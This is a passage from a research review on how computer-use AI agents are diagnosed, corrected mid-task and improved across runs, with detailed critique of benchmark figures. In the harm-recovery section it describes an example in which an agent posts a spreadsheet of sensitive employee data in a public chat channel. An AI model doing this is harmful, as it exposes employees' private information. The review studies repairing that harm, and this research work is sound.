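More than half of these failures were in reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants mostly described small slips. The agents and tasks were different, but some of the contrast arises because the studies label failures differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues count skipping a requested filter as a reasoning failure because it violates a requirement, while someone watching the recording might say only that the agent forgot to tick a box.

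Other people could reasonably draw the categories differently. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro create its own set four times, reading the Claude runs in a different order each time. No two sets shared a subtype name, though they overlapped somewhat more in meaning. Three of the attempts stopped after about 50 runs, but the one that covered all 144 had reached 40 subtypes and was still adding more.

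### How well people and software agree

Before discussing their answers, the two researchers chose the same category in 94.6% of runs and the same root-cause step in 85.8%. They had training, the agent's written reasoning and screenshots of every action, so an ordinary user with a screen recording would probably find the root-cause step harder to identify.

Independent agreement may be lower, because both researchers could see a diagnosis proposed by software. They probably didn't just copy it, since the software's diagnoses in the later tests often differed from theirs.

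That software, CUADebugger, is an agent that investigates another agent's failed run. It chooses a step, compares the screenshots from before and after the action, writes a short note and moves to another step. When it has enough evidence, it submits the root-cause step, a subtype, its evidence and a correction. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that gave a model the whole written trace and a few screenshots from the end of the run, and asked for a diagnosis in a single response.

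The table shows how often each method matched the researchers' final labels on the 144 Claude runs. In each pair, the simpler method comes first and CUADebugger second:

| Model doing the diagnosis | Same category | Same step | Within two steps | Same step and subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% → 53.5% | 20.8% → 29.2% | 38.2% → 47.9% | 11.1% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44.4% → 57.6% | 23.6% → 25.0% | 34.7% → 46.5% | 7.6% → 14.6% |
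| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.3% → 61.1% | 22.2% → 29.2% | 38.2% → 45.1% | 4.9% → 15.3% |

CUADebugger did better on every measure, but the category scores are weak. Reasoning and control accounted for 76 of the 144 failures, so a program that always chose that category would score 52.8%, one run short of Gemini's 53.5%.

The step scores are more impressive. These runs could last up to 50 steps, so a random guess would seldom find the right one. CUADebugger with Gemini came within two steps of it almost half the time, though it got both the exact step and the subtype right in fewer than one run in five. The suggested step could save a person a lot of replaying if they treat it as a place to start looking.

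On the Gemini and Qwen runs, CUADebugger found the exact step and subtype more often in three of six comparisons, equally often in two and less often in one. Each set had only 30 runs, so one run moves the score by 3.3 points.

### Does a diagnosis help the agent try again?

Zhang and colleagues also gave the diagnoses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it retry the 144 tasks it had failed. In one test, it restarted just before the root-cause step. In the other, it continued from the end of the failed run and had to clean up any damage first. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the automatic diagnoses, and one version could also look up lessons from earlier failures.

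| What Claude received | Completed after restarting near the mistake | Completed after continuing from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the history of the failed run | 20 (13.9%) | 18 (12.5%) |
| The history and a request to diagnose itself | 22 (15.3%) | 20 (13.9%) |
| An automatic diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) | 31 (21.5%) |
| An automatic diagnosis and earlier lessons | 43 (29.9%) | 37 (25.7%) |
| The researchers' diagnosis | 46 (31.9%) | 42 (29.2%) |

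Asking Claude to diagnose its own failures made almost no difference, while an outside diagnosis roughly doubled the number of tasks completed. The outside diagnosis may not account for all of the improvement, because in those runs Claude also received extra help after every action, including a description of the screen, the text on it and the predicted location of the next click. Claude received none of this help in the other runs.

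The last three rows are easier to compare because they all include the extra help. When Claude continued from the end of the failed run, it completed 42 tasks with the researchers' diagnosis and 31 with the basic automatic one. This suggests that a more accurate diagnosis helps, although the 11-task gap could be partly chance. The first test is less clear because the basic automatic version chose its own restart point, while the others used the one the researchers had identified, and the prompt formats also varied. Zhang and colleagues therefore present it as a comparison of whole packages and describe the second test as more controlled.

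Some of the recoveries may also have been easy. The task was impossible in 19 of the 144 runs, and the agent only had to say so. A correct diagnosis of such a run practically gives the agent the answer. The paper doesn't break down the recoveries by type of failure, so it isn't clear how many came from these runs.

Correcting the first mistake often wasn't enough to complete the task. After restarting with the researchers' diagnosis, Claude avoided the original mistake in 75 runs but completed only 46 tasks, so at least 29 runs avoided that mistake and still failed. The paper also reports that a new serious error followed in 46 of these 75 runs, but it may have swapped the labels for runs with and without a new error, since 46 is also the number of completed tasks.

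## Does the agent follow a correction given mid-task?

When a user sends a message during a run, the agent has already acted on the old instructions. The website keeps the filters, form entries and cart items from before the message, so the agent has to update the goal, work out which completed steps still fit it, undo those that don't, and continue.

### One shopping task, three messages

Suppose a user asks an agent to put the best-rated black desk lamp under $40 in the cart, with two bulbs that fit it. The agent has filtered the lamps by color and price, added the one with the highest rating, and started looking for bulbs. The user then sends one of these messages:

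| Message | What still holds | What the agent may have to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: "It needs a USB port too." | Both filters | The lamp, if it has no USB port |
| Revision: "Sorry, I meant white." | The price filter | The color filter and the lamp |
| Retraction: "Forget the $40 limit." | The color filter | The price filter, and the lamp if a better-rated one costs more |

A new lamp may also need different bulbs, although none of the messages mentions them. An agent can also make only half the change, adding a white lamp but leaving the black one in the cart.

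*OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that people may keep working on their computer while an agent runs, so the agent can't assume it caused every change it sees.

### InterruptBench

InterruptBench, from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026), tests these three kinds of message with 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including an online store, a map and a forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the original request to leave out a detail, include a mistake or add an unwanted condition, and wrote the message that corrected the request. The researchers checked by hand that each message was necessary.

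The researchers first let the agent finish the flawed request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth.

The main measure is the success rate within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ I[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent took after the message to complete task i. I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If an agent completes four of ten tasks, taking 3, 5, 8 and 20 actions after the message, SR(10) is 30% and SR(30) is 40%.

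The success curves rose quickly for about ten actions and then leveled off. On additions, Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 40% and 44%. The paper's counts give these final success rates for all six models, first without the message and then with it:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
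| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Without the message, success on revisions was near zero for most models, as expected for agents pursuing the wrong goal. Success without the message was higher on retractions, which is odd because every message was supposed to be necessary. Either some messages were unnecessary, or the agents sometimes ignored the unwanted condition without being told to.

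The agents clearly used the messages, but it's hard to tell how many of the remaining failures were related to the interruption, because the comparison runs never received the missing information. If Opus would have completed only 55% of the tasks with the full request from the start, then getting part of it late didn't lower its completion rate.

The messages were also easier to follow than many real ones because they were concise and always correct. A real user may misdiagnose the problem or describe it vaguely. Opus may also have had an advantage because it wrote the messages.

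More importantly, all three kinds of message correct the user's request, whereas many real corrections address the agent's mistakes. Someone who writes "You added a child, I need two adults" is repeating the original goal. The retry test in *CUADebug* is closer to this situation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually failed again even when given the researchers' diagnosis.

### What a message costs

Zou and colleagues counted actions and output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. On additions, the message changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but the amount of text rose by 8% for Opus, 22% for Sonnet and 44% for Haiku. In runs that failed both with and without the message, all three models also generated more text on average when the message was included.

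Revisions and retractions often saved the agent effort. Compared with Opus working uncorrected, Opus produced about 28% less text with both, and took about four fewer actions with revisions and eight fewer with retractions. Presumably the uncorrected agent kept looking for something the site didn't have.

Agents occasionally failed with the message on tasks they had completed without it. Depending on the model, this happened on 1 to 5 of the 165 tasks for additions, 0 to 2 for revisions and 5 to 10 for retractions. (The appendix swaps the label for these tasks with the label for tasks that went from failure to success, but the definitions in the main text fit the curves.) The counts are low partly because the agents completed few tasks without the message. For retractions, Mistral failed 10 of the 21 it had completed, and Opus failed 6 of 50. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation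 between runs.

Zou and colleagues give an example of an agent failing to act on a user's message. The agent was comparing the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, a Pittsburgh art attraction. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the directions form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edited the form and had the site recalculate the route.

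The timing of the message made only a modest difference to the two strongest models. Opus completed 47% of tasks when an addition came 20% of the way through the run and 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet's completion rate fell from 47% to 42% over the same range. The paper concludes that weaker models do worse with late messages, but its table has identical rows for different models, so I wouldn't rely on that comparison.

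### Several messages in a row

In another test, each request had three problems, and the user could send up to three messages to fix them. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. The runs with one or two messages still lacked information the agent needed, so these results don't show that frequent interruptions help.

Comparing the full three-message tests with the single-message tests is more informative, since both end with the same goals. Opus completed 42% of tasks with three messages, down from 52% to 55% with one. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well with three messages as with one. DeepSeek completed 35 tasks after two messages and 34 after three, so the last piece of necessary information didn't help it.

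### Newer models

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) tests much stronger models than InterruptBench and includes some of the comparisons it lacks. Agents receive written requests along with video from a person's point of view, as smart glasses might record it. In one task, the user asks for the tortillas they are using in the kitchen and later asks for a spread as well. The agent has to put both in the cart of a simulated store.

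In 142 of the tasks, the user changes the request by adding, adjusting, replacing or dropping something. The researchers ran each task in three ways. The agent received the final request as text at the start, the video and all the messages at the start, or the video and messages gradually during the run. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Model | Final request as text | Video and messages at the start | Video and messages during the run |
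|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 131 | 126 | 126 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 129 | 116 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 123 | 111 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 123 | 97 | 98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 107 | 61 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 61 | 55 |

Most of the drop comes from having to interpret the video and the original messages. Receiving the change during the run led to at most six further failed tasks per agent, and none for Terra. The comparison is imperfect because agents may handle video more easily in small pieces, which could hide some of the effect of a late change.

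The agents also rarely had much to undo. Only 14.6% of the updates, including changes in the video, arrived when the website already satisfied the old request and needed changing to satisfy the new one.

Agents had more trouble with changes sent after they had finished. On 98 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues compared sending a message during the run with sending the same message after the agent had declared the task complete. With the later message, Terra's success rate fell from 90% to 82%, DeepSeek's from 74% to 53% and Kimi's from 45% to 30%. In most of the tasks that DeepSeek failed only when the message came late, it found a correct new item but kept the outdated one, so a cart could end up with two lamps.

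### Can agents undo their own steps?

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, separately tested whether an agent could undo its steps. They took successful runs on desktop tasks, returned the computer to a point partway through, and had an agent go off course for one or five steps. The agent then had up to ten steps to get back. To check whether it had, they compared the screen with the earlier one and replayed the rest of the original run. If the replay no longer completed the task, something not visible on the screen had changed, such as a setting.

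Agents that simply continued with the task, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rarely restored the earlier state. Explicitly telling agents to return to that state, with a screenshot of it, raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models improved most, while open models with extra training on computer tasks improved much less, perhaps because that training mostly shows agents moving forward.

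The low rate without instructions isn't necessarily a defect. An agent can often fix a mistake without restoring an earlier screen, for example by pressing minus next to "children" and plus next to "adults". It would get no credit for this in the test unless it also ended up back at the target state.

Adding a recovery step to whole tasks made little difference to Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested this way. It went from 70.3% to 71.8% over two sets of runs, which could easily be chance. The specialized EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. A bad attempt at undoing can confuse the agent further. In one case, the agent acted as if a font menu were still open when a terminal window was covering it. It may help for users to tell the agent what to undo as well as what they want, although Bang and colleagues didn't test messages from real users.

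### Editing the goal during a run

Another approach is to give the software a record of what must change and what must stay the same. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, October 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The user sees three values for each part of the task: the one they want, the one the agent must preserve and the one the application currently shows. A task counts as complete only if

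(observed ⊨ desired) and (observed ⊨ preserve)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". For the lamp, the desired state might be one white lamp in the cart, and the preserved state might include some coffee that was already there. A separate call to the model checks new screenshots, so the agent's own report doesn't settle the matter.

TaskVM handles a change during the run in four steps:

1. The user pauses the agent, which stops at the end of its current step.
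2. The user edits the goal, and the software gives the task a new version number.
3. If the model was still choosing an action for the old version, the software discards that action.
4. The software keeps the completed steps and replans only the later ones that the change affects.

The third step stops the agent from adding a black lamp just after the user has asked for a white one. It can't recall actions that the software has already sent. TaskVM can reverse some effects of those actions, such as text in a draft. It can only compensate for others, such as a mistaken message that needs a second message to cancel it, and it marks some, such as a completed payment, as irreversible.

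An agent may also finish its earlier instructions before acting on a new one. One participant had TaskVM send four chat messages in order, then asked it to message a colleague about working overtime. The agent sent the original four before the question, and the participant was delighted. Waiting is fine for an independent addition like this, but the agent would have to apply a revision to the third message before sending that message.

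In automated tests, TaskVM passed 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that received changes by chat and 17 for one that also wrote a plan. It took more than twice as long as either. TaskVM did worse than the other two on the nine tasks that tested interruptions and edits to the goal or a detail, passing six while they each passed eight. It did better at restoring an earlier state, succeeding in 4 of 6 applicable tests, while the other agents, which had no undo command, never succeeded.

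### How people used TaskVM

Yang and colleagues then had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface. The agent's runs were prerecorded, so both interfaces showed the same actions and errors. Participants had to step in when something changed.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Interventions correct at the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
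| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s |
| People who used undo | 11 | 2 |

People felt significantly more in control and trusted TaskVM more, but they were no better at intervening. The difference in time wasn't statistically significant. The runs were recordings, so the study can't show whether a live agent would have followed the participants' changes more reliably.

The intervention results are also strange. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 succeeded only with chat, one succeeded with neither, and nobody succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the outcomes to individual behavior, but if individual skill had mattered most, some people should have succeeded with both. I suspect something in the study's design, such as which task the researchers scored for each interface, largely determined who succeeded.

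### Repairing harm already done

Sometimes the correction comes after the agent has done damage, and the user may care more about limiting that damage than about finishing the original task. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) call this problem harm recovery in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. In one of their examples, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It then deletes the message, which doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data. Next it checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains what happened.

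To find out what people want from a repair, the researchers first asked 20 people to compare plans and explain their choices. From the answers they drew eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it focuses on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it informs the people affected
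- whether it respects the user's choices

A larger group of 230 people then made 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans for written scenarios. Overall, they preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough or long-term ones. Their preferences also varied by setting. For example, they gave more weight to communication and user choice in scenarios about mental health support, and more weight to speed in scenarios about city traffic.

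When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed on which was better only slightly more than expected by chance (0.15 across 130 pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues take this as a sign of real differences in values, though some raters may also have been careless or unsure. Either way, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a repair that a particular user wouldn't.

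The researchers used the comparisons to train a small reward model that gives higher scores to plans people are likely to prefer. When harm has occurred, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes ten recovery plans, the reward model scores them, and the agent receives the highest-scoring plan as a guide.

They tested this on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a Linux desktop. Human judges compared complete runs in pairs, and the researchers fitted a strength p to each system so that

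Pr(i beats j) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The reward-model system was about twice as strong as Claude without a recovery plan, so people would prefer it about 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67% of the time. A version in which GPT-4.1 chose the plan using the eight written criteria would beat the same baseline 61% of the time.

These results don't show how much the human judgments contributed. Plain Claude didn't write a separate recovery plan first, so planning alone could explain part of the gain. A version that followed one of the ten plans at random would have separated the effect of planning from the effect of the judgments. The reward model's lead over the written criteria is also uncertain, because an automated judge ranked those two systems in the opposite order.

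Both systems also start from the point where something has already detected the harm, so they don't help with silent errors.

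## Do corrections improve later runs?

An agent can follow a correction exactly and then repeat the mistake in its next run, because its model doesn't change during a run and a new run starts without the old messages.

A correction can reach later runs in several ways:

| Means | What changes | At the next booking |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The user adds "use the plus sign in the adults row" | The agent reads the advice if the user remembers to include it |
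| Stored workflow | The passenger step gains the advice, and perhaps a check | The agent receives the workflow along with the task |
| Retrieved memory | The software saves a lesson about passenger panels | The agent receives the lesson if the software finds it again |
| Code patch | A developer changes the software around the model | Every run uses the new code |
| Retraining | A developer changes the model itself | Every run uses the new model |

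The first three deliver advice, which the agent can misread, ignore, or follow and still fail. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) separates a diagnosis, a written account of a failure, from a repair, which turns a failed task into a successful one. The method in *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) automatically edits an agent's guidance, then checks on the next run whether the edit affected the agent's behavior as expected. If the agent uses the adults row as instructed but the website then resets the passenger count, the agent has followed advice that doesn't address the cause of the failure.

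### Why one later success proves little

Suppose an agent books the right flight half the time. It fails, the user writes a note, and the next run succeeds. The next run would succeed half the time even if the note were useless, so measuring whether the note helps takes repeated runs with and without it.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on an agent that can learn from demonstrations, selected 30 OSWorld tasks that the agent had failed without a demonstration. The agent then averaged 40.3% over five new runs of each task, still without a demonstration. A useless note added after the original failures would therefore have appeared to produce a large improvement.

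*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this variation. In ten attempts at each OSWorld task, an agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. On about 42% of the tasks, then, a user could see both success and failure without having changed anything.

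Their main measure, Pass^k, estimates how often k runs of the same task would all succeed:

Pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs of a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If the agent books the right flight in three of five runs, Pass^1 is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Pass^2, the estimated chance that the agent would get two delegated bookings both right, is C(3, 2) ÷ C(5, 2) = 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

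The last column of this table shows what would happen if every task were equally hard and every run independent:

| Model | One run succeeds | Three runs all succeed | Three successes if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The real agents do much better than the figures in the last column because their failures cluster in particular tasks. This is encouraging for people who write guidance, because a note is more likely to prevent a recurring failure than a random one.

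Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment can also make an agent less reliable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made such changes, none of which had any bearing on the task, the share of tasks Claude completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. A workflow that works today could therefore fail next month because the website has a new design. Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words didn't reliably help, as it made two of three smaller models more consistent and the other less so.

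Clearer instructions helped all three of the larger models. The rate of three successes rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. A clarified instruction is about the simplest correction to carry over, because the user only has to save the text. But the researchers took their clarifications from the programs that graded the tasks, whereas a real user would have to work out what was unclear in the first version.

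They also let agents retry a failed task up to five times. Specific feedback from a simulated user helped more than learning only that the attempt had failed. The difference was largest for Kimi, whose rate of three successes was 63.4% with specific feedback and 49.6% without it. But the agents got this feedback while retrying the same task, as Claude did when Zhang and colleagues gave it a diagnosis of its failure, so neither experiment shows that a correction would still help a month later.

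### Past successes and edited plans

Liu and colleagues tested later runs directly, using the same six web tasks as in their study of diagnosis. Magentic-UI's web agent, running on GPT-4o, attempted each task and several variations of it five times each. The researchers watched the recordings to decide which runs had succeeded.

| What the agent received | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 27.9% |
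| The task and a record of an earlier successful run | 61.4% |
| The task and a plan learned from earlier success | 68.1% |
| The task and that plan with a user's edits | 73.5% |

The record listed individual actions, such as opening a drop-down menu or typing into a field. The plan listed only the main steps, which leaves more for the agent to work out but is easier to apply when the details change. The plan's 6.7-point lead over the record is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for both averages are more than 30 points wide.

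Storing a plan from an earlier success added about 40 points before users corrected anything, and their edits added another 5.4. The gain from edits was 2.5 points on flights, 2.2 on housing and 4.4 on pets, and the overall averages imply about 8 points on each of the other three tasks.

It would take roughly 1,100 independent runs of each version to reliably detect a rise from 68.1% to 73.5%. The experiment had a few hundred in total, so the edits may have helped by more than 5.4 points or not at all. The flight result is still discouraging. The unedited plan failed on more than half of the flight runs, which left plenty of room for improvement, but three people's edits hardly changed the failure rate.

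### How ReUseIt builds a workflow

ReUseIt has the agent practice a task before the user relies on it. The software then writes a workflow from what went right and wrong:

1. A language model creates three variations of the user's task. One changes a value, such as the date. One changes a category, such as one-way to round-trip. One changes the website.
2. The agent attempts the original and each variation five times, for 20 runs in all.
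3. A model reads the successful runs and writes a plan of the main steps.
4. A model looks through the agent's messages from failed runs for actions that went wrong, and turns each into a check to make before or after that action.
5. For each of those actions, a model finds out how the agent managed it in a successful run and writes this down as a recovery action.
6. A model attaches the checks and recovery actions to the matching steps of the plan.

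In the flight example, a failed run might include the message "I couldn't add an adult", which leads to a check that the panel shows the requested passengers. The recovery action comes from a successful run in which the agent clicked the plus sign in the adults row.

A person's reply to a failure message is added to the same workflow. For example, "make sure the panel shows two adults before you search" would become a check, and "click the plus sign in the adults row" would become a recovery action.

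Twenty practice runs on the flight task take about 53 minutes one after another, at an average of 2 minutes 38 seconds each, though the software can run them in parallel. The method also needs at least one successful run to learn from. Liu and colleagues chose five attempts per task because this produced at least one success in their experiments. If an agent never gets past a certain menu, it has no recovery action to copy, and a person who knows how the menu works could help a lot.

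### Results on fifteen websites

Liu and colleagues then tested ReUseIt on 15 tasks from a public set, each on a different website and most with three variations. The tasks included finding out how to update a router and listing sushi restaurants in London.

| What the agent received | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 24.2% |
| The task and a record of a successful run | 41.4% |
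| The task and a learned plan | 48.6% |
| The task and a ReUseIt workflow without recovery actions | 50.1% |
| The task and a full ReUseIt workflow | 70.1% |

Nearly all of ReUseIt's lead over the learned plan depends on the recovery actions. Without them, the agent still made the checks and could retry a failed step, but it did only 1.5 points better than the plan. It did better on six websites, equally well on four and worse on five. Liu and colleagues noticed that agents retrying without advice tended to repeat the same error. This suggests that people's guidance should explain what to do when a check fails, as well as what to check.

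Some of ReUseIt's advantage over the simpler methods may come from extra practice and computing time, since it drew on as many as 20 practice runs and gave the agent extra attempts at difficult steps. A fairer test would have given the other methods the same number of attempts.

GPT-4o judged success in this experiment from the agent's answer and the last three screenshots. A person rechecked 45 of its judgments, and the published scores correspond to these counts:

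| | Judge said success | Judge said failure |
|---|---|---|
| Person said success | 23 | 6 |
| Person said failure | 4 | 12 |

The judge and the person agreed on 35 of the 45 runs (77.8%). Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.528 out of a possible 1. The judge was too strict slightly more often than it was too lenient, so its errors probably didn't inflate the average much.

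Judging errors could still distort the comparison if the judge was more lenient with some methods than others. Liu and colleagues describe the 45 judgments as a 15% sample, which implies about 300 runs, but the four main methods together had more than 1,000. The audit may therefore have covered only one method. Random judging errors could not easily explain the 21.5-point gap between ReUseIt and the learned plan, but an audit of each method would have been more convincing.

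### Repeating a task and changing it

A correction can still work after one kind of change but fail after another. "Use the plus sign in the adults row" should still work with a new date, and probably for a round trip. But another website might use a drop-down menu for passengers, which would make the advice useless or misleading. Advice to check the passenger count before searching would apply in all three cases, although it helps the agent less with what to click.

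ReUseIt's main averages combine repeats of the original task with all its variations, so they don't show how well a workflow works on tasks that differ from the original. But Liu and colleagues report that records of past runs helped with the original tasks, while on the variations they were less useful than plans. This makes sense, since the exact clicks in a record depend on the page where the agent made them.

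The paper also gives separate success rates for repeats of its six earlier tasks (28.0%) and for variations (22.5%). Because the variations outnumbered the original tasks, the overall average should be about 24%, but the published average for the agent with no workflow is 27.9%. The separate rates may come from another batch of runs, and they are weak evidence of how much harder the variations were.

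On the restaurant task, the workflow's success rate varied widely across the four versions, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 41.6 points. If the agent ran each version five times, the only rates that fit these figures are 0%, 40%, 60% and 100%, so the workflow would have worked every time on one version and never on another. A user who had tried only the version where it always worked would have had good reason to trust it.

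It is also unclear whether the agent had already practiced on the test variations. The paper's introduction calls them unseen, but its method section describes only one set of variations, which the agent used for practice. If the test reused that set, the 70.1% partly measures how well the agent repeats tasks it has practiced.

### What user guidance added to ReUseIt

Liu and colleagues returned to the first six tasks to test whether people could improve these workflows. The nine people who had rated ReUseIt's failure messages gave guidance, which the software merged into the workflows. When the agent ran the tasks again, the average success rate went from 86.5% to 87.0%.

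The two averages cover different tasks, so this half-point increase doesn't measure the effect of the guidance. The first average covers all six tasks, while the second leaves out prices and research papers, where participants were satisfied and changed nothing. The remaining four include flights, the hardest task, which lowers the second average.

A comparison of the same tasks before and after guidance looks better:

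| Task | Before guidance | After guidance | People who gave guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 67.5% | 76.7% | 3 |
| Housing | 86.7% | 90.0% | 2 |
| Pets | 86.7% | 88.9% | 3 |

These three tasks improved by 4.9 points on average. The fourth, news, scored 92.5% with guidance, and its starting score must have been between 78% and 100%, given the six-task average. The average gain across the four tasks with guidance was therefore between about 2 and 7 points.

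That gain could still be chance, since the improvement on the housing and pets tasks comes from only two extra successes. For housing, the original workflow succeeded in 13 of 15 runs, one person's workflow in 14, and the other's in 13. For pets, two people's workflows succeeded as often as the original, and the third person's had one more success.

Flights account for most of the remaining gain. Two people's workflows succeeded in 80% of runs and the third person's in 70%, an average 9.2 points above the published rate of 67.5% before guidance. That earlier rate can't come from 20 runs, because it would require 13.5 successes, but it would fit 27 successes in 40 runs. If there were 40 runs and guidance had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

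The confidence intervals also show how little data there was. The interval for the success rate on the housing task before guidance runs from 29.3% to 144.0%. It extends past 100% because the researchers calculated it from only three versions of the task.

There was also less to correct than in the first study. The agent already succeeded in 86.5% of runs, so it could improve by at most 13.5 percentage points. For each task they reviewed, participants saw only one run with a ReUseIt workflow. If those runs were typical, about six in seven had succeeded, whereas participants in the first study knew that every run had failed.

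This ceiling doesn't explain the first study's results, since edits to the flight plan added only 2.5 points even though there was plenty of room for improvement. ReUseIt may use guidance better because it stores a correction as a check and repeats the step if the check fails. The 9.2-point gain on flights is consistent with this explanation, but different people wrote the guidance in the two studies, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

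Liu and colleagues expect more capable agents to need only the main steps, leaving users to adapt workflows to their own preferences. These preferences may become a larger part of what people contribute, because an agent can learn how a passenger panel works from practice runs, but not that someone would pay $30 more to avoid a 6 a.m. flight.

### Demonstrations

A person can show the agent how to do a task instead of describing it. The UI-Mate software turns a recording of the demonstration into a checklist of smaller tasks, each with a goal, a sign that it is complete, and descriptions of the actions. The agent sees the whole checklist but receives detailed steps only for the current item. If the screen differs from the demonstration, the agent is supposed to follow the screen.

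Tencent's researchers tested this on 33 long office tasks, running each task three times with a demonstration and three times without:

| Measure | Without a demonstration | With a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed in full | 17 of 99 | 35 of 99 |
| Average partial score | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Average length | 173.3 steps | 216.0 steps |

Runs with a demonstration were longer because agents without one often stopped partway through the job. The number of tasks with a perfect score rose from one to five. If that means a perfect score in all three runs, only 15 of the 35 complete runs came from tasks the agent completed every time.

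These results show that demonstrations can help an agent do a task, but they reveal little about human teaching. People only cleaned up demonstrations from a stronger agent that had already completed the same tasks. The agent was also tested on the same task it had been shown, so it didn't have to adapt what it had seen.

*UI-Mate* also includes ten very long tasks, most of them in the game-making program Godot, with demonstrations recorded by people. With the demonstrations, the agent's average score rose from 76.8% to 81.2%. Its score improved on four tasks, stayed the same on three and fell on three. The agent received online tutorials along with the demonstrations, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole gain.

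One Godot task shows how a demonstration can prevent a silent error. The agent had to choose which bullet a game character would fire. Without a demonstration, it picked the right bullet file but attached it to one copy of the character instead of the template for all copies. The two operations look almost identical on screen. The demonstration showed someone opening the template first, and the agent that received it did the same.

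Demonstrations can also make an agent perform worse. With demonstrations, the average score on the 30 OSWorld tasks that the agent had previously failed rose from 40.3% to 65.8%, but scores fell on four of them. The researchers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the recorded procedure or followed it when it conflicted with what was on the screen.

The harder test is whether a demonstration helps with a related task. People recorded 45 demonstrations for this test, but the researchers have reported only a trial on ten. The demonstrations helped overall once the researchers repeated the recorded segment to match the number of items in the new task. For example, a recording of someone processing one invoice would need three copies of that segment for a task with three invoices. Even then, the results weren't stable enough for the researchers to present as a main finding.

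### Patches and reusable memory

Unlike advice, a patch to an agent's code works without the agent having to remember or interpret it. In *Learning from Failure* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model examined failed runs, proposed fixes and wrote changes to the agent's code. People lightly checked the changes. The success rate of OpenCUA-72B, an openly available model, rose from 42.3% to 48.9% on OSWorld without further training.

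The people in this process approved fixes and didn't have to find the problems themselves. That may be a good use of their time, but a patch affects every task the agent does, so a bad one could cause mistakes across many tasks. The gain of 6.6 points came from the whole process. To measure how much the human check contributed, the researchers would have to compare these results with those from applying the same patches without approval.

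Retrieved memory is more selective. In *From Interaction to Capability*, Chen, Li and Qin (2026) built a memory for agents that operate phones. After each task, a model looks for parts that worked, even if the whole task failed. It saves each part as a reusable operation, with the inputs it needs, its expected result and a way to verify that result. It replaces details such as names and dates with blanks to be filled in for the next task.

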